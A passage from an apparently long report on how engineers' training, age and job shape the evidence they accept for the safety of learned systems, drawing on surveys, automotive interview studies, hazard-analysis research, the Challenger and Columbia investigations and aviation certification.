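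Papers on the safety of learned parts made up 15 of the 80 entries from safety conferences and journals (19%) and 19 of the 53 from machine-learning conferences (36%). The entries add up to slightly more than the totals given elsewhere in the study, but correcting this wouldn't change which share is larger. The higher share at machine-learning conferences is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Askarpour and colleagues that the machine-learning community tends to ignore the problem. Their conclusion does have some support, because papers with a safety word in the title are a tiny fraction of what machine-learning conferences publish.

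Their most worrying result came from a search of six years of the Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, which found no papers on the safety of systems with learned parts, although many papers there used machine learning. If that symposium is typical, what people are building may affect their attention to safety at least as much as their original discipline does.

### Age and new ideas

One of the formal-methods experts blamed the gap between research and industry partly on "the dismal lack of mathematical abilities of the iPhone generation", and partly on universities that were dismantling their theory courses. Half of the experts surveyed thought universities gave formal methods too little attention. If they are right, young engineers may ask for proofs less often because they never learned to write them. In a survey that recorded only age, this difference in training would look like a difference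 between generations.

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in *Planck's Principle* (1978) by looking up when 67 British scientists accepted the evolution of species after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859. Those who still had not accepted it ten years later tended to be older. But age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 at most, and among the scientists who did accept evolution, the older ones did so as quickly as the younger ones.

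That evidence covers only one theory and 67 men who were prominent enough to leave a record. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin used far more data in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientist lived on. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the field, while everyone else published 8.6% more on average. Papers by newcomers to the field were unusually likely to become highly cited.

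The deaths of star scientists do seem to change their fields, though not quite for Planck's reason. The people who entered the field afterwards were outsiders to the star's circle who seem to have stayed away while the star was in charge. They did not have to be young, and the star's death didn't change what older scientists believed. The equivalent in engineering would be a head of verification or a chief scientist whose preferences decide what everybody else submits as evidence. A survey of individual beliefs could completely miss this effect, because it comes from the person's position.

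In *Is Science Really a Young Man's Game?* (2003), the philosopher K. Brad Wray concluded that the evidence doesn't support the belief that young scientists are better at making important discoveries or that old ones resist change more. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, had already described the people who start them as very young or very new to the field, so newness rather than youth might be the explanation. Wolfgang Haken was new to the field but not young. He was 48 when he and Kenneth Appel proved the four-colour theorem with a computer in 1976. He had learned much of his mathematics from a single teacher and had earlier worked as an engineer.

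Seniority also did not predict opinion in a large survey of AI researchers. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Answers varied with the region where respondents had taken their first degree. The typical forecast was 30 years among those who had studied in Asia and 74 among those who had studied in North America. Training may not explain this difference, since people usually grow up in the region where they study, and a forecast doesn't show what someone accepts as evidence. Still, the result suggests that studies that consider only career stage may miss other influences on opinion.

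### A study that could separate age, training and job

To find out whether training changes what people accept, a researcher could give engineers from both backgrounds the same release decision and vary the evidence at random. Suppose the system is an emergency brake with a learned pedestrian detector. Each engineer reads a short file and decides whether to approve it. Half the files include a proof that the brake controller always acts on an alarm, and, independently, half include a long record of clean tests. The analysis would then estimate

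A = a + b₁P + b₂T + c₁(F × P) + c₂(F × T)

A is 1 if the engineer approves the release and 0 otherwise. P is 1 if the file contains the proof, T is 1 if it contains the test record, and F is 1 if the engineer trained in formal verification. Then b₁ is how much a proof raises the approval rate among engineers with the other training, and c₁ is how much larger or smaller that increase is among those who trained in verification. If the popular stereotype is right, c₁ is positive and c₂ is negative. The full equation also needs terms for F, age and job on their own, and for age and job multiplied by P and T. Otherwise an effect of being 60, or of working for an aircraft maker, could be mistaken for an effect of training.

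This would take about 350 engineers, each judging four files, if a proof raises approval by 30 percentage points among verification people and by 15 among machine-learning people, so that c₁ is 0.15. If approval rates are near one half, the standard error of c₁ is about 1/√n, where n is the number of decisions for each combination of training and proof. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, 0.15 must equal 2.8 standard errors. That gives n ≈ 350, or 1,400 decisions across the four combinations.

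The study would need more than 350 people if age, training and job are strongly correlated in the sample, as they usually are in real life. Even 350 is three times Field's sample, and would require 3,500 invitations at Field's response rate or at least 17,500 at Gleirscher and Marmsoler's. Garavel and colleagues got 76% of their experts to answer, so personal invitations to well-chosen people would probably work better.

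Researchers can separate age from professional generation because some people enter a profession late. But in a survey carried out only in 2026, everyone who entered in 2016 has ten years of experience, so no statistical method can separate the effect of the methods in fashion when they started from the effect of ten years on the job. Researchers have to repeat the survey some years later to distinguish the two.

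The hardest people to find are those with unusual combinations of training and work, such as someone with a PhD in verification who now tests chatbots. Publication records could help, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, shows one way to use them. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 216 keywords for AI safety or AI ethics and that a language model judged relevant. They scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords by the number of all matching keywords, then gave each author a score based on their papers.

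They then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper. They report that 83.1% of the links joined authors from the same community. To check whether chance could produce this, they shuffled the community labels among the authors 1,000 times, and separately rewired the links while keeping each author's number of links fixed. Neither procedure produced comparable separation. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities.

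The same method could show whether verification and machine learning are as separate as people assume, but a study of training should take its labels from something independent of the shared papers, such as the subject of each person's doctoral thesis. When labels come from keywords, two people who write a safety paper together both get credit for its safety keywords, so co-authors tend to look alike even if they chose each other at random. Shuffling the labels afterwards removes this similarity from the baseline but not from the real result, which exaggerates the difference between the two. More than half of the authors with at least two papers also had keywords from both communities, so the result depends heavily on how the analysis treats them.

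Thesis records and later papers would also identify people who moved from one field to the other. Researchers could check whether those people offered a theorem, a held-out test, or both as evidence before and after the move. A change after the move would suggest that the job influenced the evidence they offered, though people who were already losing faith in proof may have sought jobs that rely on testing.

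Random assignment would help separate the effect of training from the tastes that lead engineers to choose it. A company with more applicants than places on a verification course could choose among them at random, wait a year, and give the brake files to everyone who applied. All the applicants would have wanted the training, so a difference between those who got a place and those who didn't would be hard to attribute to taste. The experiment would still measure only the effect of one course on working engineers, which may be much smaller than the effect of five years of graduate school on a 22-year-old.

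## Interviews with engineers who work with learned components

Without such an experiment, researchers can interview engineers who already have to make decisions like the one about the brake. Most of the interviews come from the car industry, and many of those from Sweden. Engineers there have to apply standards written for ordinary code to camera systems trained on photographs.

### What the standards expect

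Developers who follow ISO 26262 for cars or DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, break each safety requirement into smaller ones until each corresponds to particular code and the tests that check it. "The car must brake for a pedestrian" might lead to "the controller must send a brake command within 50 milliseconds of an alarm". An assessor can then ask to see the code that sends the command and the test that timed it, or pick any line of code and ask which requirement it serves.

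An assessor can follow the trail only as far as the network that raises the alarm. The network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and would look much the same in a network that grades fruit. Its ability to detect pedestrians comes from the fitted parameters, and no engineer can identify which of them detect an adult in a dark coat. The assessor can still inspect the training process and the photographs.

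ISO 26262 is also hard to apply to learned software. A principal engineer interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the standard gives guidance on how many hardware faults per hour are acceptable, but for software it prescribes a process and no failure rate. That makes sense if a careful programmer could have avoided every software fault, but a network may miss one pedestrian in a thousand without anybody having made a mistake.

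Newer documents fill part of the gap. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers systems that have no fault in the usual sense but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that fails to recognise an unfamiliar stop sign. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), written by four engineers at the car supplier Bosch, explains that the standard requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring the cars on the road. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) cites two later documents, ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles (2024) and ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving (2025). Neither is a full international standard, because PAS and TS mark specifications that ISO publishes while a subject is still developing.

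In America, the UL 4600 standard, now in its third edition, specifies what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must contain, according to *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022). Aviation has moved more slowly. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning, which offers guidance for systems that assist a person or work alongside one. The standards body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing ARP6983, a process for certifying learned components, but it was still a draft in early 2025.

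These standards leave many decisions to the people who apply them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* notes that under ISO 21448, developers have to work out for themselves how to collect the evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient. An engineer's training could strongly influence both choices.

### A safety case for a camera

In seven sessions between December 2021 and April 2022, a team based mainly in Gothenburg interviewed 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and a company that labels images for training. The interviewees included system architects, product owners, AI engineers, data scientists, a test engineer, a compliance officer and a system safety engineer. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports the findings on data and suppliers, and *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues,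 2023) reports those on requirements. To protect the interviewees, neither paper links quotations to jobs, so we can see what people disagreed about but not whether safety staff disagreed with machine-learning staff.

The interviewees broadly agreed that a safety case for a camera system has to document how the developers chose the photographs, who labelled them and by what rules, and how each of these decisions relates to the car's safety goals. One expected assessors to ask for all of this and for the machine-learning process behind it. Another said that a carmaker can't just rely on a supplier's promise that the system works, and needs to know what data the supplier used in case somebody sues. An engineer worried about lawsuits would collect the same records regardless of what evidence they personally found convincing.

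The interviewees disagreed about where to start. One began with a requirement for the whole car, that it should not hit an object more than once in a billion hours, and divided this into requirements for smaller and smaller parts. Another described how redundancy makes the division manageable. If several algorithms and sensors check for the same pedestrian in parallel, each can have a modest target, because they are unlikely to all miss. Three detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would together miss one in a billion, but only if they fail independently. Knight and Leveson's programs did not fail independently, and networks trained on similar photographs could easily miss the same pedestrians.

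A third interviewee rejected the traditional "V-model" for autonomous driving. Car engineers who follow this model break requirements down step by step and then test each level against its requirements. The interviewee thought it would be impossible to capture a self-driving car's behaviour this way, so the team would instead begin with rough requirements and learn from road tests how the car ought to behave. A colleague in the industry kept the traditional method for everything except the learned part.

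Testing also changes the specification. Developers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as motorways in daylight. One interviewee described repeatedly testing the function and adding restrictions to the domain until the remaining hazards were acceptable. If the network does badly in snow, for instance, the developers can rule out snow. This can make the car safer as long as it can detect when it has started to snow, though a verification engineer may find it odd to write a specification after seeing the results. Interviewees said that detecting the limits of the domain was itself difficult.

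### Whether data can be a requirement

If engineers can't trace a requirement to the network's parameters, they can try to trace it to the data instead, as some teams in the Swedish study did. One team specified in writing how much data to collect and how it should be distributed. Others doubted that anyone could know this in advance, because they found out what data they needed by training a network and looking at its mistakes. One interviewee asked how to tell whether a dataset contained not just enough children but "enough variety of children". A requirement for 10,000 pictures of children is easy to check, but it doesn't ensure variety, because all the pictures could be of one school class.

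Even a target for the network's accuracy can leave the important part open. Engineers usually report two numbers for a detector:

recall = pedestrians found / pedestrians present

precision = pedestrians found / alarms raised

An interviewee asked whether a recall of 100% would be good enough if precision were only 50%. Such a detector finds every pedestrian but raises as many false alarms as correct detections. If the car brakes hard every time, the drivers behind it might prefer a detector with lower recall and fewer false alarms.

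The clearest disagreement was between carmakers and their suppliers. Suppliers reported that carmakers pushed them for well-defined measures of data quality, which they found hard to come up with. One person said customers usually gave very abstract requirements, such as never missing a pedestrian. Another said clients sent precise requirements for labels, along with data that made those requirements impossible to meet. A carmaker has to approve parts it didn't build, so it has a reason to want numbers in a contract even if its engineers had the same training as the supplier's.

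At a workshop where people from the industry voted on which problems mattered most, consistent labelling got five of the 31 votes on labelling, and the precise placement of outlines got none. One interviewee explained that when hundreds of people label images, they interpret the instructions differently and put the same type of object in different classes from one picture to the next. Machine-learning teams therefore also depend on a written specification, though one for annotators rather than programmers.

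Habibullah and colleagues believe that the gap between traditional requirements work and machine learning is partly "a gap in training and backgrounds", because data scientists without a software background often build the learned components. This is close to the idea this report examines, but they offer it as an opinion and didn't compare the answers of people with different backgrounds.

The ten interviews about training data and monitors are more useful for this purpose, because Heyn and colleagues give each person's role. A requirements engineer complained that ISO 26262 doesn't cover whether data is representative. A functional safety manager, discussing the confidence scores that networks give with their answers, asked, "what can actually go wrong here?" A participant who developed and tested driving functions asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. The safety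 manager asked about consequences and the developer about quantities, as their training would suggest. But all three wanted guidance they didn't have, and the developer wanted a specification as much as anyone.

Participants' views on monitors also fit the stereotypes of their roles poorly. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a network's output while the car is driving, much like the simple second channel in a reactor. Companies often make the monitor responsible for safety because they can develop it under the existing standards. A function developer objected that this merely moves responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when both should contribute. The participant who developed and tested functions pointed out that requiring a second source to confirm each object lowers the share of real objects that the system reports. The same person called the network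 a black box, first because nobody can say why it does things and later because the supplier won't reveal the details, a problem that a better contract could solve without any progress in mathematics.

Two things weaken this comparison. The ten interviewees included a model developer and a data scientist, but the paper quotes neither. The interviewers, who specialise in requirements, also asked everybody about the difficulty of specifying data, so it isn't surprising that everybody talked about missing specifications.

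### Two meanings of "risk"

Some of the friction comes from a word that both professions use. For machine-learning engineers, risk is the average loss, and in the usual calculation every example counts equally. Safety engineers typically multiply how often something happens by how bad it is. Abrecht and colleagues show how to translate one into the other, by giving each example a weight wᵢ for its severity:

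(1/m) Σ wᵢ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Suppose network A misses one pedestrian close to the car and 200 far away, while network B misses ten close by and 50 far away. If every miss counts equally, A has 201 errors and B has 60, so B looks better. If a miss close to the car counts 100 times as much, A scores 300 and B scores 1,050, and the ranking reverses. Developers can get a similar effect during training by including extra copies of the severe cases.

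Someone who knows about braking distances and injuries has to judge whether 100 is the right weight, because the formula doesn't determine it. But the formula does show that a machine-learning engineer and a safety engineer who disagree about A and B may be using different weights, with no deeper disagreement about evidence. The Bosch engineers sorted their 14 safety concerns into four groups partly so that different teams could see which ones were theirs.

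### Leaked photographs and outdated requirements

A held-out test is only informative if the network hasn't already seen the test examples. Engineers call it data leakage when information from the test data gets into training. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people at one carmaker about this problem. Two designed systems, six built learned components or prepared their data, and two were verification engineers. In the car industry, a verification engineer is usually someone who tests a system against its requirements, and nothing in the study suggests that these two wrote formal proofs.

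One engineer had caused a leak by pooling the images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, with 70% for training and 30% for validation. This method is standard, but it fails with video. If a car records ten nearly identical frames while it waits at a crossing, and one of them lands in the validation set, the chance that the other nine all land there too is 0.3⁹, or about one in 50,000. The validation set then consists almost entirely of scenes that the network has already seen, so a low error rate is little evidence of how it will perform on new streets.

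Babu and colleagues conclude that knowledge of leakage is fragmented across roles. Machine-learning engineers described it as a problem of splitting data, while designers and verification engineers talked about whether the data was representative and covered enough scenarios. Both concerns are valid. Even with a perfectly clean split, testing on photographs from sunny streets doesn't show how a system performs in snow. A dataset that covers all kinds of weather still produces an inflated score if the same scenes appear in both the training and test data.

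The roles differ less than that conclusion suggests. People in all roles defined leakage in much the same way. All six who worked on learned components had encountered it themselves, in industry or in earlier projects, while the designers and verification engineers reported no cases from their own work. One designer didn't think about leakage at all, because designing the system's architecture didn't require it. People's knowledge matched their daily work, which suggests that their jobs shaped it at least as much as their training did.

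The machine-learning engineers were also suspicious of good results. One said that people should doubt and recheck performance that looks "too good to be true". Others looked for near-duplicate images by using a ready-made network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then measuring the distances between the lists. This method may still miss a street that a car has filmed once in each direction, and one engineer said the team had found such a case.

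Requirements can also mislead by going out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They use "requirements debt" for the backlog that builds up when developers retrain a network, replace a sensor or add a function without updating the documents. A team might add a prediction of where a pedestrian will walk next but never write down how accurate it has to be. A test engineer then has nothing to test it against, and a proof about the old specification no longer covers the system. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues made the same complaint about programs that change.

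The interviewees described rapid change. One said that new methods of risk analysis give different scores, so testing has to adapt. Another said that crash-test rules that used to be European now vary from country to country. But Saeeda and Abraham mostly infer the debt from the pace of change. Few of the published quotations describe a document that was out of date or any harm that resulted.

Approval becomes harder still if a car continues to learn after it is sold. For *Safety assurance for automated driving systems that can adapt using machine learning*, Ballingall, Sarvi and Sweatman (2023) interviewed leading experts from regulators and industry around the world about such systems. The researchers point out that existing frameworks for approving vehicles were written for human drivers, without anticipating software that modifies its own driving. According to a talk at the ITS Australia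 Summit (2023), they identified ten themes for a new framework and asked the experts whether they supported the themes and thought them feasible.

Adaptation is as much of a problem for people who trust tests as for people who want proofs. A run of clean trials puts an upper bound on the estimated failure rate only for the version tested. If the system changes overnight, testing has to start again unless somebody can argue that the change did no harm, and the old test results can't show that.

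### Ten minutes with a hazard analysis

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues showed safety engineers' methods to people who work on machine learning. They interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies in the summer of 2022. All assessed or managed the social and ethical risks of learned systems, such as a chatbot treating people from poor districts worse. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. None had expertise in safety engineering.

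The interviewer explained each of two methods in about five minutes, with a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples, and then discussed it for about ten. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which goes through a system part by part, the analysts score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for its severity S, how often it occurs O, and how hard it is to detect D, and deal first with the failures that have the highest product:

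risk priority = S × O × D

(Rismani and colleagues describe the third score as the likelihood of detection, with 10 as the most likely. Engineers normally run the scale the other way, since otherwise the faults that are easiest to catch would get the highest priority.)

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Its users begin with the losses they want to prevent and draw the loops through which people and machines control one another. For each control action, they ask how it could be unsafe. A car might fail to brake when it should, brake when it shouldn't, brake too late or release the brakes too soon. All of these can happen without any part breaking, so STPA is useful for analyzing a neural network, which can run exactly as its parameters specify and still fail to detect a pedestrian.

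The practitioners strongly agreed that both methods would bring structure to work that they mostly did by brainstorming, reading and ad hoc tests. FMEA resembled exercises that some of them already used. They liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what those people could lose. Many would have liked to use the methods earlier in development, when a design is still easy to change.

Their objections were partly about the technology. A research scientist said that the functions inside a large model have no clear boundaries, so they can't be listed part by part. Others asked how either method could work for a system with no fixed purpose, such as a large language model. One scientist said it was often impossible to tell whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely. If the chatbot's unfairness gets S = 7 and D = 9, raising the likelihood score O from 2 to 9 raises the priority from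 126 to 567, which could move it from near the bottom of the list to the top. An ethicist thought that STPA's loops would oversimplify society.

Other objections concerned companies. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might have to hire a new type of person. Product teams earn recognition for launching products, so an analysis that delays a launch doesn't help them. Again, a safety engineer who joined the same team would face the same incentive.

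Rismani and colleagues did find one difference between disciplines. Once a team had found a problem, engineers tended to suggest technical remedies such as new training data or filters, while ethicists, social scientists and designers preferred policies, explanations and changes to what users see. This difference concerns how to fix a system, and doesn't show that the two groups needed different evidence to believe something was wrong. The interviews recorded first impressions, so they can't show whether either method would catch more problems than brainstorming does. In an earlier study of eight practitioners, Nikolas Martelaro and colleagues reached the less encouraging conclusion that existing hazard-analysis tools can't readily support machine learning.

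### Distrust in four fields

Any divide between the two professions over whether to trust test scores should appear when researchers discuss leaderboards, the public rankings of language models. Some leaderboards rank models by their scores on fixed benchmarks, while others, called arenas, rank them by people's votes on which of two answers is better. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about both kinds. Three worked on natural language processing, two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area.

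According to the paper's text, all eight interviewees were sceptical of the rankings, although its count of coded interviews lists only six under "pragmatic skepticism". Seven knew that companies can tune a model to do well on a fixed benchmark. The language researchers, who produce and use most of these benchmarks, were no more trusting than the rest, which counts against a simple clash between trusting and distrusting professions.

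The paradox in the title is that the researchers kept using rankings they distrusted. This part of the finding is weaker, because five of the eight knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and only three described using them to narrow down their choice of models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew. One systems researcher had chosen ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. Researchers in that group didn't ask for a formal guarantee when they needed a tool, although their field values such guarantees.

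The fields differed in what reviewers expected of a paper. All three language researchers said that reviewers wanted comparisons with the best current models, and one had been asked about larger models that a university couldn't afford to run. Researchers in human–computer interaction reported no such pressure, and neither did those in systems and privacy, where reviewers judge a contribution by its privacy bounds and formal proofs. A language researcher who distrusts benchmarks will therefore still report benchmark scores, and readers who infer that researcher's beliefs from the paper will get them wrong.

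One of the two systems and privacy researchers came closest to thinking like a verification engineer, trusting the mathematics of the ranking method but not its input data. The other worried that models had trained on the test questions. The carmaker's machine-learning engineers had the same worry about their photographs.

### What eight people can tell us about a profession

Even unanimous answers from a small group are compatible with a wide range of opinion in the population. Suppose the eight researchers were a random sample from their fields and all of them were sceptics. If a share p of the population is sceptical, the chance of drawing eight sceptics is p⁸. Setting this equal to 0.05, as in the calculation for clean trials, gives p = 0.69, so nearly a third of the population could still trust the rankings. For the carmaker's two verification engineers, the same calculation gives 0.22,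 so an opinion they both held could still be a minority view among verification engineers.

The interviewees were volunteers rather than a random sample, and researchers found many of them through their own contacts or earlier interviewees. People who agree to spend an hour talking about data quality probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Most of the eight leaderboard interviewees were doctoral students, and the researchers recruited through a single university department. In the Swedish group interviews, people answered in front of colleagues, which may have made them more cautious. The two papers from those sessions draw on the same 19 people, and other Swedish studies come from the same universities and a small group of companies, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests.

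People also describe their work as they remember it or as they would like it to be, and a larger sample would not solve this problem. Mojica-Hanke, Palacio and colleagues (2024) give some idea of how much this matters in *Perspective of Software Engineering Researchers on Machine Learning Practices*. They studied software-engineering researchers who apply machine learning to tasks such as completing code or finding security flaws. They combined 47 survey responses and 14 interviews with an analysis of 195 research articles, so they could compare what people recommended with what the field had published.

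The researchers recommended tuning a model's settings systematically, exploring the data before training, checking results by hand, involving human experts in the evaluation, and considering qualities other than accuracy. Each practice appeared in at most 20% of the articles. The articles commonly reported a split between training and test data, a measure such as accuracy, and a comparison with simpler methods. They rarely discussed what happens once a model is in use.

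These researchers work in software engineering, which has a long tradition of written requirements, but when they used machine learning they mostly published the kind of evidence that machine-learning researchers publish. Their tools and reviewers may have influenced them more than their original field did. Some of the gap could also be an artefact of the comparison, since researchers with limited space may leave out checks they carried out. An interviewer would have to watch them work to find out.

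## Ethnographies of engineering organisations and research groups

Ethnographers watch people work, often for months or years. When the events are already over, some reconstruct how a group worked from its memos, minutes and testimony. The sociologist Diane Vaughan did this for NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up soon after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The project took her ten years, according to Psych Safety's summary of *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that it became an ethnography when the archives led her back into years of earlier decisions.

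Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, reissued in 2015) traces the decision to habits that managers and engineers shared. It rejects the then-usual account that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly overruled their engineers.

### A worry without numbers

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle Challenger's two booster rockets against hot gas. The night before the launch, the forecast for the morning was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below that temperature.

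The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard testimony about the prelaunch teleconference. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued that cold rubber would seal a joint more slowly, as a brick fills a crack less readily than a sponge. He had also inspected the boosters from the 53°F flight and found jet-black grease where gas had blown past the first O-ring.

In an account for the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalls that NASA staff asked him several times to quantify his concern and that he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying to get data on cold rubber since October. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that much more had got past on the cold flight, but he could say only that the forecast was "away from goodness in the current data base".

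Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, rejected the reasoning. His colleague George Hardy was "appalled" by it, though he said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour to confer. A senior manager asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had presented the recommendation against launching, then joined the other managers in reversing it. He told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready, but that evening its staff were trying to prove that they were not, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

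This reversed the burden of proof. Normally, missing data stops a launch because nobody can show that it is safe. With no change in Boisjoly's evidence, the group slipped into allowing a launch unless someone could show that it was dangerous.

The second rule was also almost impossible to satisfy. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, remarked that a proof that the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held. Suppose each of the six joints of this type had an independent five in six chance of holding in the cold. An engineer could truthfully have said that each joint would probably hold, but the chance of at least one failing would have been 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about two in three.

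The case for launching was no more quantitative. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. The calculation for trials without failure puts the chance of losing the next flight below about 12%, but only if that flight resembles the earlier ones, which was the point in dispute.

Training does not easily explain who supported the Challenger launch and who opposed it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes all 34 people on the teleconference as engineers. Lund had the same training before and after the half-hour break. His decision changed when his role and the question he had to answer changed, although he may still have believed that the launch was unwise.

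The Commission instead blamed the launch decision mainly on poor communication. The senior officials who approved the launch didn't know about Thiokol's first recommendation or the recent trouble with the seals, and the Commission thought they would probably have stopped the launch if they had known. The statistician Edward Tufte, whose objection appears in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, thinks the engineers could have won the argument by presenting the results for all the O-rings together. If Tufte is right, Boisjoly had more quantitative evidence than he realised, and NASA's standard of evidence was easier to meet than it looked.

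### How damage became normal

Vaughan's best-known idea, the normalisation of deviance, explains why Boisjoly had so little data. She told Times Higher Education that behaviour that outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

Chapter 8 of the Columbia report describes how this happened. She wrote most of the chapter, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The designers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings, so the first erosion violated the design. Engineers analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate that much damage, and kept flying. When erosion occurred again, they could say it was within their experience. Somewhat worse erosion then extended that experience, and with it the range they accepted. Each decision looked reasonable by itself. Because the problem was considered understood,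 a test of cold rubber had low priority, and the engineers who needed the results in January 1986 didn't have them.

NASA did the same with pieces of insulating foam that broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle. After Challenger, NASA flew 87 missions without a major accident. Then in January 2003 a large piece struck the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds into its flight, and the damage destroyed it on re-entry. While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers asked for images of the area. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could have done only with the images. The engineers also reported a computer estimate of the damage, which they described as incomplete and uncertain. The manager who passed it on took it for a rigorous result, and the spoken summary left out the uncertainties. Managers could therefore give a number more weight than a good argument without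 one, even when the people who had calculated it didn't trust it.

The Board concluded that managers should have accepted qualitative evidence when lives were at immediate risk, but this is easier to say in hindsight about two flights that ended in disaster. Shuttle engineers dealt with many anomalies on every mission, and neither investigation counted how often worries raised without numbers turned out to be wrong. NASA did sometimes listen, and stopped launches, in some cases for months, over faulty wiring and cracked parts that could obviously lead to the loss of a shuttle.

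### Aircraft that hardly change

NASA treated a short record as if it were a long one. Airliners do have a long record, and the sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that this record is the main reason anyone can know how safe they are. Downer's earlier article *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) sets out the steps of the argument.

Since no test can cover a billion flight hours, regulators officially rely on testing the parts and multiplying the failure rates of duplicate parts. But duplicates can fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. Birds fly in flocks, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely. Tests also resemble real use only in the respects that somebody thought of. To check that an engine can withstand a bird strike, testers fire freshly killed birds into it, because thawed ones have lost moisture, and specialists still argue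 about the species, number and speed. Even small differences between the test and real use matter when the claim is about one failure in a billion hours.

Airliners turn out about as reliable as regulators predict, even though by this reasoning the predictions should be worthless. Downer's explanation is that regulators in practice rely on how earlier aircraft performed rather than on the tests. Once they are satisfied that the changes in a new model will do no harm, they expect it to perform similarly.

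This works because aircraft makers change their designs slowly and investigate failures thoroughly. They put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades, although both would have saved fuel. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1953 and 1954, engineers found that the corners of the rectangular windows concentrated stress, which pressure tests had failed to show, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Such a specific lesson remains useful only while the design stays much the same.

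Downer's counterexample is Concorde, which differed from other airliners in almost everything, including its wings, alloys and cruising height. It made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash. Downer cites an estimate that somebody who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash, a risk of about one in ten million per flight. At that rate, there would be only a one in 200 chance of a fatal crash in 50,000 flights. Concorde was probably much more dangerous than ordinary airliners, though one crash is too few to tell by how much.

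The claim about slow change is harder to test. Slayton and Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regard the move to composites as radical. Downer replies that this shows how conservative the engineers are. Because he counts both caution and apparent boldness as evidence of caution, he needs an independent measure of how much a design has changed, and he doesn't offer one. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he accepts that regulators can't precisely define a "light modification" either, so a lot depends on the judgement of people at the manufacturer. He comes closest to a claim about training in the same article, where he finds it increasingly credible that managers with business degrees have displaced engineers in setting Boeing's priorities. That claim rests on very few incidents, and he himself warns against drawing large conclusions from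 so few.

What would the argument mean for a learned system that its developer replaces every few months? Suppose that a chatbot's record shows a failure rate of at most p per request, and that its successor responds differently to a share d of the same requests. In the worst case every changed response is a failure, so the limit for the successor is

p + d

If p is one in a million and d is 1%, the limit is about 1%, and the old record has lost nearly all its value. Most changed responses will be harmless, but only new tests can show that.

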